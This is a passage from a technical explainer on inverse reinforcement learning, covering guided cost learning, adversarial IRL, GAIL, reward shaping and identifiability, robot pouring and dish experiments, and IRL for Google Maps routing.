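where i runs over the demonstrations, j runs over the sampled trajectories, and ρⱼ is a trajectory's share of the total weight. Each step lowers the costs of the demonstrations and raises the costs of the samples, with 79% of the upward push in the example going to the trajectory that costs 1. If that trajectory resembles the demonstrations, the two pushes largely cancel. If it doesn't, the current cost wrongly favours a motion that people do not use, and the step makes it dearer.

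A poor choice of q makes the estimate unreliable. If the controller produced the lowest-cost trajectory with a probability of only 0.001, a hundred runs would have a 90% chance of missing it, and a single appearance would carry a weight of 368 and dominate the estimate. The ideal q is proportional to exp(−C), because all the weights are then equal and even one sample gives Z exactly. But sampling from that distribution requires a controller that already performs well under the cost, and the cost is still being learned.

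### Letting the controller improve the sample

Finn and colleagues dealt with this circularity by improving the cost and the controller in turn. The controller starts out random, or roughly tracks the average demonstration. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Run the controller on the robot a few times and add the new trajectories to the sample.
2. Update the cost, using the demonstrations and every trajectory collected so far.
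3. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost.

Most earlier IRL methods solved the forward problem again for each new guess at the cost. Guided cost learning trains the controller by only one small step between cost updates, and uses the training runs to estimate Z as well. The method is called "guided" because the controller's runs move towards low-cost trajectories as it improves, and samples there matter most for the estimate.

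The algorithm updates the controller with a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. For each moment of the movement, it uses the recent runs to fit a linear model of how the torques change the arm's state. It then computes the best controller for those models with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard technique from control engineering. Because the models are accurate only near the recent runs, the algorithm limits how far the controller can change in one step. The limit also stops the controller from adapting too closely to an early, unreliable cost.

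If the controller were trained only to minimise expected cost, it would eventually repeat a single best movement, which would be useless for estimating a sum over many movements. The algorithm can therefore minimise the expected cost minus the entropy of the trajectories. The distribution that minimises this objective is proportional to exp(−C), which is the ideal q.

The sample mixes trajectories from several versions of the controller, so the algorithm divides by each trajectory's average probability under all of them when computing its weight. When training on small batches, it also adds the demonstrations to the sample. Otherwise the network could lower the cost of the demonstrations without limit, since nothing like them would appear in the estimate of Z to offset the gain. Finn and colleagues found that this often happened. The probability that a person produces a given demonstration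 is unknown, so they estimated it by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to the demonstrations.

They checked these choices on a simulated point mass, with 40 demonstrations from a known distribution. Estimating the demonstrators' distribution reduced accuracy only slightly. The KL divergence between the learned and true distributions, over 100 time steps, was 273 with the estimate and 231 with the known distribution. When they dropped the importance weights, as Kalakrishnan and colleagues had suggested, the average movement was roughly right but the movements varied far too much. Dropping the entropy term also gave roughly the right average, but with no variation.

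### A network cost and its two regularisers

The cost at each time step is

c = ‖Ay + b‖² + λ‖u‖²

where u lists the torques, y is the output of a neural network that takes the robot's state, and training sets A, b and the network's own parameters. Finn and colleagues fixed λ, the weight on effort, by hand. In simulation, the networks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, compared with the 22 weights of the Pittsburgh model, and the researchers had a few dozen demonstrations per task. Many settings of so many parameters make the demonstrations look cheap. Earlier work had dealt with this by keeping parameters small, but in a deep network a small change to one parameter can affect the cost far more than a large change to another.

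Finn and colleagues instead penalised the way the cost changes along a trajectory. Write cₜ for the cost at step t. The first regulariser adds up

[(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²

over the steps of demonstrated and sampled trajectories. It is zero when the cost changes at a steady rate. The second adds up

[max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]²

over the steps of the demonstrations only, to make the cost fall as the person proceeds. The paper describes it as encouraging a strict decrease, but the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1 in a single step. The table applies both to three short sequences.

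| Cost at four successive steps | Steady-rate penalty | Falling-cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8, 8, 8, 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 8, 5, 8, 2 | 117 | 4 |

The middle sequence would be hard to use for training because the cost is flat until the last moment, so a controller that hasn't reached the goal gets no indication of which way to move. A steady slope provides that indication throughout and also removes the rapid wiggles that often come with overfitting.

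Each regulariser builds in an assumption about the task. Favouring a cost that changes at a steady rate suits a task in which every part of the movement brings the goal a little closer, but fits badly where the true cost changes sharply, such as at the point where a plate breaks. Finn and colleagues acknowledge that sharp changes are sometimes preferable, but slowly changing costs captured all the behaviour in their experiments. Favouring a cost that keeps falling assumes that the task consists of reaching some final condition and that the person makes continual progress towards it. This fits putting a plate in a rack, but not stirring a pot or wiping a table, where the hand keeps returning to places it has already been. The plate doesn't have to move closer to the rack the whole time, because if a person draws it back to clear the rack's edge, the network can still learn a cost that falls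 during the detour.

The researchers tested the regularisers by removing one at a time in two simulated tasks. The steady-rate penalty improved performance significantly in all four settings, and without it the arm never got a peg into its hole. The falling-cost penalty helped in three of the four.

### Pegs, plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on three simulated tasks. In one, a point moves around obstacles in two dimensions. In another, a three-link arm reaches past obstacles to a target. In the hardest, a seven-joint arm inserts a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep. The demonstrations came from controllers trained on a known cost. Finn and colleagues compared their method with relative-entropy IRL and with Kalakrishnan and colleagues' method, after extending both to use the same kind of neural-network cost.

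Guided cost learning generally succeeded on tasks that were too hard for the two earlier methods. Those methods generally gained nothing from more samples, because they drew every sample from the same distribution. This supports Finn and colleagues' explanation, since the three methods differed mainly in where their samples came from.

They then used one arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. A person demonstrated each task by moving the arm by hand. The paper's main text reports 25 to 30 demonstrations per task, but its appendix reports 20 for the dishes and 30 for the pouring. Each run lasted five seconds, and the torques were updated 20 times a second.

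In the first task, the robot started out holding a plate and had to place it gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack, and training used a tenth position between them. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up in the right slot unbroken. The researchers also tried a hand-designed cost, which produced a fast, aggressive movement that cracked one of the plates during training.

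The other task was to pour almonds from one cup into another, so the robot had to keep its cup upright on the way and then tip it. The target cup stood somewhere in a rectangle of 28 by 13 centimetres, and the robot had to find it by camera. Finn and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on 3,000 images from the demonstrations. The autoencoder reduced each image to the positions of two points, which the cost function used along with the position and velocity of the gripper. They put 15 almonds in the robot's cup and counted how many reached the target, so the pouring percentages are the share of almonds that landed in the target cup, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

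| Task and type of cost | Relative-entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, with its own controller | Guided cost learning, cost reused for a new controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | – |

Relative-entropy IRL had more samples than guided cost learning in every row, so it didn't fail for lack of data. It used 100 samples for the dishes, compared with 90 for guided cost learning. It used 150 for each of the two test positions of the cup, compared with 75 and 130.

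The affine cost in the last row applies the formula directly to the state, without a network, so the cost is a quadratic function of the state. The best tilt for the cup can then change only in proportion to the other measurements, such as the distance to the target. The robot would therefore have to tip the cup gradually as it approached, which may be why no almonds reached the target. A network can represent a preference for keeping the cup upright until the last moment.

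These results were strong for the time, on a real robot with no hand-made cost features, but they come from only two tasks. Finn and colleagues also did not compare their method with behaviour cloning on the robot, so the results do not show that inferring a cost worked better than copying the demonstrated movements.

### A cost that holds only nearby

The last column of the table shows whether the learned cost is useful on its own. The researchers froze it and trained a new controller for a different position of the plate or the cup. This worked for the dish task. In the pouring task, the new controller got about five of the 15 almonds into the cup, compared with nearly 13 when the cost and the controller were learned together in the new position.

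The difference arises because the gradient changes the cost only along the demonstrations and the sampled trajectories, and all the samples come from near a controller that is moving towards the demonstrated behaviour. Elsewhere the cost is whatever the network happens to return, as it was for ground in Milton Keynes that nobody drove on. A new controller starting from scratch passes through such regions and can settle on a bad movement that happens to have a low cost. If the cost is still being learned, that movement enters the sample with a large weight and the next update raises its cost. Finn and colleagues add that practice in a new position provides information about how the task can vary, which a few demonstrations cannot cover.

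*Guided Cost Learning* therefore suggests keeping the learned controller for such tasks and discarding the cost. This solves the practical problem but gives up much of the reason for inferring a cost, which was to plan with it in situations nobody demonstrated. The controller is specific to one cup position, so the robot has to repeat the training for any other position, with the demonstrations still available. Training takes 75 to 130 runs of five seconds each, or about 6 to 11 minutes of movement, plus the time to put the almonds back.

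An attempt to learn costs directly from camera pixels failed, and Finn and colleagues concluded that the problem was too underdetermined. Human demonstrations make this worse because a person guiding the arm by hand is likely to appear in the images but is absent when the robot practises alone. A network can then separate demonstrations from practice by detecting the person, and a cost that is low whenever somebody is standing by the robot explains the data well without describing the task. Reducing each image to the two points avoided this by discarding nearly everything else in view.

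### Sampling methods since 2016

Later researchers kept the sampled estimate of Z but changed how they obtained the samples. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which repeatedly nudges a trajectory towards lower cost while adding random noise. The method works with linear and neural-network costs and was tested on autonomous driving. But it requires known dynamics, because it calculates how each action affects every later state.

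Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that matching whole trajectories is the main obstacle to larger problems. Their method compares the demonstrations with short stretches of simulated behaviour and combines what it learns from each stretch into one cost. It requires a simulator that can restart from any state along the way. In a 1,000-step task with a simulated hopping robot, stretches of five steps led quickly to a poor score of about 1,100. Stretches of 20 reached 3,072, close to the expert's 3,222. Stretches of 100 reached 3,083 but took about ten times as much simulation.

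The same method made some progress on learning from pixels. In a car-racing game with images of 96 by 96 pixels, it achieved 40% of the expert's score, while the best of three other methods achieved 9%. The car learned to keep to its lane and take sharp bends, but not to drive fast enough. Simulation also avoids the problem of having a person in the picture. Xu and colleagues caution that local optimisation may tie the learned cost to the optimiser used in training, and they had not tested whether the cost transfers to other optimisers. Finn and colleagues had a similar problem with pouring.

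In 2025, *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* repeated the old objection that sampling close to the demonstrations can leave out diverse and informative examples of worse behaviour. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) built directly on guided cost learning but updated the cost after each demonstration instead of waiting for a batch. The logarithm of Z makes this difficult because it mixes all the samples, so they replaced it with an upper bound. This reduces the objective to the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples.

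This change gives every sample the same weight. In the example with costs of 1, 2 and 4, each trajectory would get a third of the upward push instead of 79%, 19% and 2%. Equal weights are correct when the controller already samples in proportion to exp(−C), so the simplification relies on the controller adapting as the cost changes. In simulation, the new method's score on the hopping robot was 0.80 of the expert's, compared with 0.69 for guided cost learning. On a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the scores were 0.68 and 0.25. These scores are averaged over all of training, so they also reflect how fast each method learns. Ghanem and colleagues gave every method the same new type of controller, so the figures do not describe guided cost learning in its original form.

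Another line of work began when researchers noticed that guided cost learning is equivalent to a kind of adversarial training, in which one network learns to distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour.

### Why most robots now copy actions

By 2026, most robot learning from demonstrations used some form of behaviour cloning. Gammelli and colleagues describe a broader shift from separate modules for perception, planning and control to single networks that turn sensor readings directly into actions. Prominent examples are vision-language-action models, which generate the robot's movements from camera images and written instructions. Large data sets, more realistic simulators and more computing power made the shift possible.

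The pouring experiment illustrates why IRL became less widely used. If engineers plan to keep the controller and discard the cost, cloning is a much simpler way to get the controller. It doesn't require estimating Z or having the robot practise during training. Cloning also handles images better, because a demonstration supplies the correct action for every frame, whereas IRL has to infer from whole trajectories what in the images gave them a low cost.

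IRL's advantages over cloning were that it needs fewer demonstrations and that its errors accumulate more slowly. Xu and colleagues cite a result that the total error of standard cloning can grow with the square of a task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. They prove that their own method's error grows only in proportion to the length. But a developer with a very large collection of demonstrations has less need for a method that works with few, and the collection is more likely to include the states a robot drifts into.

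Cloning now also has some of the flexibility that a cost was supposed to provide. Gammelli and colleagues describe robots that estimate their own confidence and ask for a demonstration when it is too low. A network can also learn to act on a stated goal, such as a target position for the gripper, including goals that differ from those in its recordings. Other versions of cloning give more weight to the better actions in a mixed set of demonstrations. They need a reward to identify those actions, and a cost inferred by IRL could supply one, so engineers can combine the two approaches.

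A controller alone is hard to adapt when the robot or its surroundings change, because it doesn't include an objective for retraining. Xu and colleagues tested this by learning from experts whose motors worked perfectly and then adding noise to the motors. They could use the learned cost to train a new controller for the noisy conditions, but could only reuse the old controller when they had learned it with a method that imitates without recovering a cost. At the highest noise level, the retrained hopping robot achieved 67% of the expert's original score, compared with 6% for the reused controller. For a simulated four-legged robot with a 111-dimensional state, even the retrained controller scored only 15%.

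## An ant robot with disabled legs: how much of the cost can be recovered

Xu and colleagues could retrain a robot with noisy motors because they had kept a learned cost. Whether this works in general depends on how much of the expert's cost can be recovered from the demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran a harder test. They learned a cost from a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, disabled two of its legs, and had it learn to move again using only that cost. The ant learned to crawl with the cost from one method. The other methods failed, including one whose policy had performed almost perfectly when all four legs worked.

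### A classifier with the cost inside

Fu and colleagues built on generative adversarial networks, which researchers introduced in 2014 to produce realistic images. The method trains a discriminator to estimate the probability that a sample is real rather than generated, and a generator to produce samples that raise that estimate. In robotics, the demonstrations are the real samples and the controller is the generator.

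Let p(ξ) be the probability that the person produces trajectory ξ, and q(ξ) the probability that the controller does. The best possible discriminator returns p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator learns this whole ratio, but engineers can usually compute q for their own controller, which leaves only p to learn. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, filled in the known q and used the noisy-optimiser formula for p:

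D(ξ) = (exp(−C(ξ))/Z) / (exp(−C(ξ))/Z + q(ξ))

In the earlier example, three trajectories cost 1, 2 and 4. The controller produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while the noisy optimiser would produce them with probabilities 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the discriminator returns 78%, 46% and 7%. Once the controller produces them as often as the person does, the discriminator returns 50% for all three, but the costs inside it are still 1, 2 and 4.

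Training this discriminator turns out to be the same as guided cost learning. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function, and the gradient for the cost is the maximum-entropy gradient. The controller's side matches as well. It minimises the average of ln(1 − D) − ln D, which simplifies to

C(ξ) + ln q(ξ) + ln Z

Since ln Z is the same for every trajectory, the controller minimises expected cost minus entropy, exactly as in guided cost learning.

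The paper also gives a reason to prefer this kind of training to cloning. Suppose half the demonstrators pass a tree on the left and half pass it on the right. If a policy too simple to represent both routes is trained to make all the demonstrations likely, it will spread its probability over both routes and the space between them, where the tree is. An adversarially trained policy tends to settle on one side, so it loses variety, but its behavior looks like something a person did.

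### Imitation without a cost

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a cost function if the aim is to act like the expert. Learning one takes a lot of computation, and researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behaviour their cost functions produce.

Ho and Ermon describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's expected cost is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the cost of that state and action. They proved that if the cost can be any function of state and action, maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning returns a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. This is feature matching with a separate feature for every pair of state and action. The costs are the multipliers on the matching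 constraints, like the weights in the Pittsburgh derivation, so an algorithm that matches the frequencies directly doesn't need the costs.

Exact matching would be a mistake with limited data, because the policy could never do anything absent from the recordings. The method, usually called GAIL, instead uses a discriminator to estimate how much the two sets of frequencies differ, and trains the policy to reduce that difference. Each round, it runs the policy, trains the discriminator to tell the policy's steps from the expert's, and improves the policy using the discriminator's output as a temporary cost.

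Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts trained on known costs. On the harder physics tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. On one task, reaching for a target with an arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost.

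The discriminator is not useful as a cost function after training. When imitation succeeds, it outputs 50% for every step, so every step has the same cost and any behaviour is optimal. Earlier in training its output varies, but it only compares the expert with the robot's policy at that moment.

### Two costs for one corridor

Even a method that keeps its cost can recover the wrong one. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a family of changes to a cost that never affect the best behaviour. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add the discounted difference in potential to the cost of each move:

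c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. In an endless discounted task, the last one's contribution shrinks to zero, so the total for every trajectory from a given start changes by the same amount. This is called reward shaping, and engineers use it to make tasks easier to learn. As Fu and colleagues recount, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other addition is guaranteed to preserve the optimal behavior when the dynamics are unknown.

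Suppose a trolley runs along a corridor of three rooms, and the task ends when it reaches the charger in room 3. A green button moves the trolley one room to the right, and a red button moves it one room to the left. Red does nothing in room 1, the leftmost room. Each press has a cost of 1, with no discounting. We can shape this cost by giving each room a potential equal to the number of presses it is from the charger, which is 2, 1 and 0 for rooms 1, 2 and 3. Shaping adds the next room's potential to the cost of a press and subtracts the current room's, so green in room 1 has a shaped cost of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

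| Room and button | True cost | Shaped cost | Leads to | Leads to after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, green | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2, green | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, red | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

From room 1, pressing green twice costs 2 under the true cost and 0 under the shaped one. A wasted press of red beforehand raises these to 3 and 1. Every route to the charger costs 2 less under the shaped cost, so a noisy optimiser behaves identically under both. With β = 1, it presses green 63% of the time in room 1 and 79% in room 2 under either cost, so we could not work out which one the person had, even from a million recorded trips.

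Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that green moves the trolley left and red moves it right. The best plan from room 1 under the true cost is now to press red twice. But the shaped cost of pressing red twice is 3, while pressing green costs nothing and leaves the trolley where it is, so a planner using the shaped cost presses green forever.

The planner fails because we recorded the cost by button. If we record the shaped cost by the rooms a move connects, then going from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 has zero cost whichever button does it, and the planner still finds the charger after the rewiring. A network that takes only the state and the action as input can't distinguish a button from the move it makes, so the cost it learned for each button depends on the old wiring.

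### Separating the cost from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial IRL, starts from the discriminator that contains a cost but applies it to single steps, because judging whole trajectories gave estimates too noisy to learn from. Written with costs, it is

D(s, a, s′) = exp(−f) / (exp(−f) + π(a | s))

where π is the robot's current policy. If f can be any function of state and action, it settles at −ln π for the expert's policy. That is how much worse each action is than the expert's prospects in that state, so for a perfect optimiser it is the shaped column of the table. Such a cost mostly tells a robot to copy the expert's actions.

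They therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first, g, is the cost and depends only on the state. The second, h, is a potential that can account for the shaping. In the corridor, ignoring noise, g would be 1 in rooms 1 and 2, and h would be 2, 1 and 0. After training, the engineer keeps g, discards h, and trains a new policy on g in the new surroundings.

The theorem behind this split requires that the true cost depend only on the state and that the dynamics be deterministic and satisfy a condition called decomposability. Then g is the true cost plus a constant, and h is the expected cost from each state onwards, also up to a constant. To see why, suppose two state-only costs produce the same behaviour. They can differ only by a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which must be the same for every action in s because neither cost depends on the action. So all the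 states that can follow s have the same potential Φ. In the corridor, room 1 leads to rooms 1 and 2, and room 2 leads to rooms 1 and 3. All three rooms must therefore have the same potential, so the two costs differ at most by a constant.

Decomposability means that chains of this kind connect every state to every other. It fails on a chessboard where each move goes to a neighbouring square, because every move leads to a square of the other colour. Without discounting, adding 1 to the cost of every black square and subtracting 1 from every white one changes the total cost of all routes with the same start and length by the same amount, so demonstrations can't reveal the change. With the altered costs, a new robot that can also stand still will wait on a white square. Fu and colleagues point out that the condition holds if every state can lead back to itself.

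They state this part of the theory for random dynamics too, but it needs a further condition to hold there. Suppose both buttons lead to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. The rooms count as connected under decomposability, but we can't learn anything about either room from the person's choices, because both buttons have the same effect. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, lists deterministic dynamics among the theorem's conditions.

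Random transitions need not prevent recovery. Fu and colleagues first tried the method on small worlds with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The state-only version recovered the true reward and performed optimally when they drew new probabilities. Four actions with different transition probabilities in each of 16 states give 48 equations for the 16 potentials, which is normally more than enough. A version whose reward also depended on the action recovered a shaped reward, and in the new world it did only slightly better than acting at random.

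### The altered maze and the disabled ant

They then ran two larger tests. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the other, they trained the ant to run, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, they learned a reward in the original setting, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in the altered one. GAIL has no reward to freeze, so they transferred its policy as it was. Fu and colleagues report average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

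| Method | Reward depends on | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial guided cost learning | State and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning | State only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Adversarial IRL | State and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Adversarial IRL | State only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | – | −8.5 | 315.5 |

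State-only adversarial IRL was the only method that passed either test. In the maze it did almost as well as training on the true reward, while the other methods pushed the point towards the old route, which the wall now blocked. The intact ant had run sideways, but the disabled ant learned to turn and face forwards, then crawl on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Its score was only 41% of the score from training on the true reward, so the learned reward described the task only well enough to get the ant moving.

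GAIL's result is the weakest evidence here because its policy was not retrained in the new setting. The comparison between the two versions of adversarial IRL is more informative because both used the same training procedure, and in both cases the policy was retrained.

Restricting the reward to states lowered scores in tests without transfer. On standard tasks with 50 demonstrations, unrestricted adversarial IRL performed about as well as GAIL. The state-only version scored 1,089 on the ant, compared with 1,239 for the unrestricted one, and 892 on a simulated running cheetah, compared with 1,840. A state-only reward can't penalise effort, which depends on the action, and this may explain part of the gap. The adversarial form of guided cost learning, which evaluates whole trajectories, worked only on the simplest task, balancing a pendulum. Because it had barely learned the original tasks,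 its failures in the transfer tests are hard to interpret.

Later work has found adversarial IRL useful but unreliable. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that it did poorly on control tasks whose goals varied, even with plenty of samples. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) added direct supervision from the expert's actions, and training became faster and less variable. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) used adversarial IRL to learn rewards from ships' routes in the Arctic, then froze the rewards and trained new policies on them. These policies reached goals held out of training in 59% of episodes, compared with 9% for random movement. Fu and colleagues' split between a state-only reward and a shaping term transferred best, at about 81%. But full routes planned with the unsplit rewards were 12 to 14 times too long, while maximum causal entropy IRL, the older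 method, produced the most realistic routes.

### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Suppose we have so many demonstrations that we know the person's policy exactly, and the person really is a noisy optimiser with β = 1. Rearranging the maximum causal entropy equations gives

c(s, a) = −ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V(s) is again the value of state s in the backward pass. We know π and can measure P, but nobody observes V, and every choice of V gives a cost that reproduces the policy perfectly. There is one free number per state. In Fu and colleagues' small worlds, the policy contains 48 independent probabilities, while a cost that depends on state and action has 64 entries, which leaves 16 undetermined.

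In the corridor, setting V to zero gives costs of 0.46 for green and 1.00 for red in room 1, and 0.24 and 1.54 in room 2. These costs are −ln π, so they depend only on how often the person presses each button. Setting V to 1.30 in room 1 and 0.76 in room 2 gives the true cost of 1 for every press. Both sets of costs fit the recordings. The recordings do rule out an all-zero cost, because pressing red in room 1 leaves the trolley where it is, so V(1) cancels and the press costs 1.00 whatever V is. Rawat and Rust use this example to show that a perfect fit to behaviour is no evidence that the cost is right.

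One way to narrow the possibilities is to watch the same person under different dynamics. A cost that fits the old wiring differs from the true one by a shaping term Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the room each button used to reach. A cost that fits the new wiring differs by Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), with the rooms the buttons reach now. If a single cost fits both, these terms must be equal for every button:

- Green in room 1 used to lead to room 2 and now leads nowhere, so Φ(2) − Φ(1) = 0.
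- Red in room 1 used to lead nowhere and now leads to room 2, so Ψ(2) − Ψ(1) = 0.
- Green in room 2 used to lead to room 3 and now leads to room 1, so Φ(3) − Φ(2) = Ψ(1) − Ψ(2), which is 0 by the line above.

Φ is therefore the same in all three rooms, so the shaping term vanishes and only the true cost is left. We didn't have to assume that the cost depends only on the room. More recordings in the old corridor would not help, even from a different starting room, because the wiring would be the same. In Rawat and Rust's summary, a general result proved by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch in 2021 shows that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ enough. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2022 result by Rolland and colleagues, who found conditions on the environments under which a reward transfers even though the data do not fully determine it.

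Demonstrators who discount the future differently can help in the same way, because potentials that cancel at one discount rate do not cancel at another. Without discounting, a wasted press of red in room 1 adds 1 to the total under both the true cost and the shaped one. For someone who gives each later press half the weight of the one before, the direct route costs 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 under the true cost and the route with a wasted press costs 1.75, so the waste adds only 0.25. Under the shaped cost it still adds 1. An impatient person with the true cost would therefore waste presses more often than one with the shaped cost, and the recordings could distinguish the two. Rawat and Rust cite 2024 work by Yao and colleagues showing that both the reward and the discount rates can be identified from experts with different planning horizons.

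With a single environment, the result depends on which moves are possible. Rawat and Rust cite another 2021 paper, by Kim and others, on maximum-entropy models with a finite number of states. It requires, among other things, that the graph of possible moves be aperiodic, meaning that the numbers of moves in which one can return to a state have no common factor greater than 1. The chessboard doesn't meet this requirement, because a piece can return to its square only after an even number of moves.

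An algorithm can also keep every reward that fits instead of picking one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. They assume a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible score, and keep the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can come close to the one an optimal expert would give, even if none of them is nearly optimal. But they all act in the same world, where shaping changes every policy's score by the same amount, so adding more of them cannot help distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it.

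### The same problem in economics

Economists reached the noisy-optimiser formula separately, in work on dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust extended the logit model to people who make a sequence of choices and care about the future. In Rust's model the person is a perfect optimiser, and the random disturbances are things the person knows and the researcher doesn't, such as being in a hurry that day. With Gumbel disturbances, the choice probabilities and the equations for V are the same as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The two fields attribute the randomness to different causes, but researchers can't determine from recorded choices which cause is correct.

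Economists had a practical reason to worry about identification, because they fit these models to predict what people would do under untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world. There is little past evidence of what Danes would do if the tax fell, so Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and computed what would happen under different taxes.

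Economists usually assume that the cost of one action in each state is already known, which supplies the one missing equation per state. In the corridor, if we know that green costs 1 in both rooms, the recorded choices imply that red also costs 1. But we might instead assume that green is free, because it takes the trolley where it needs to go. The recorded choices would then imply costs of 1 and 2 for red, as in the shaped column of the table. The model would fit every trip but still fail after the rewiring, which is why Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous."

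Sometimes one option has a value that can plausibly be fixed in advance. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction online, one paid episode at a time. A reader can always stop, and stopping has no further costs or benefits within the serial. Setting the value of stopping to zero let the researchers use adversarial IRL without assuming that rewards depend only on the state. That assumption would make no sense here because the reader is choosing whether to pay. They used the result to predict the effects of new pricing, and concluded that publishers should charge for the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free.

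### When the ambiguity does no harm

Ho and Ermon's question suggests the reply that any cost producing the right behaviour will do if the robot only has to do what the person did, in the place where the person did it. For shaping, this is correct as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. Shaped costs then give the same best action from every starting point, including ones the person never used. They can even be better to work with. In the corridor, both buttons have a true cost of 1, so a planner that looks only one press ahead can't choose between them, but with the shaped cost, it goes to the charger.

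Some changes are harmless too. If the building starts charging for the green button, we can add the charge to either cost and get the same plan, because the shaping still cancels. The charge has to be in the same units as the cost, though, and we can't learn those units from demonstrations alone. Rawat and Rust report that economists have found classes of predictions that hold no matter which of the rewards that fit the behavior is the true one.

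The reply also assumes that the demonstrations cover the states the robot will reach. In states without demonstrations, the cost function is much more ambiguous than shaping alone would make it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 paper by Kang and colleagues, who showed that methods like GAIL do not determine the value of actions outside the expert's recordings.

The dynamics that matter are the robot's own. In Milton Keynes, people drove the cart that the cost map was meant for, and people taught the PR2 to pour by moving its arm, so the person and the robot were subject to much the same physics. A robot arm that learns by watching someone carry a cup has different joints, motors and weight from the person's arm, so it faces changed dynamics from its first attempt, even in the same kitchen.

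## Google Maps routes: linear and deep costs compared at scale

The destination changes with each request to a navigation app, but the app plans for the same roads its users drive on, so a cost inferred from their trips does not have to work for a new body or new dynamics. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to a road network of about 200 million states. They believe it is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. They also ran several older methods on the same trips with several kinds of cost, which shows how much a neural network improves on a weighted sum.

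As in the Pittsburgh study, the states are road segments and the actions are turns. The features include distance, surface, speed limit, road type and the travel time predicted from past traffic. The demonstrations are anonymized trips that Google Maps users made over two weeks, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for testing. An average drive covers 9.7 kilometres and about 100 segments. A separate, smaller data set covers two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters.

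### One cost for every destination

A road can have the same cost wherever the driver is going, but a policy has to depend on the destination, because the best turn for the airport may be the wrong one for the station. If each segment leads to two others, a table of costs for the whole network has 400 million entries. A table of policies needs that many entries for each of 200 million destinations, or 8 × 10¹⁶ in all. A neural network could represent the policies more compactly, but the service would have to run it at every step of every requested route, which Barnes and colleagues consider computationally untenable. With a cost function, Google can compute each road's cost in advance, store it, and answer each request with an ordinary search for the lowest-cost route.

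Shaping is harmless here too, because it doesn't change which route to each destination has the lowest cost. This holds even if a road closes, since a closure removes some routes without changing the costs of the others.

### Noisy at first, then the cheapest path

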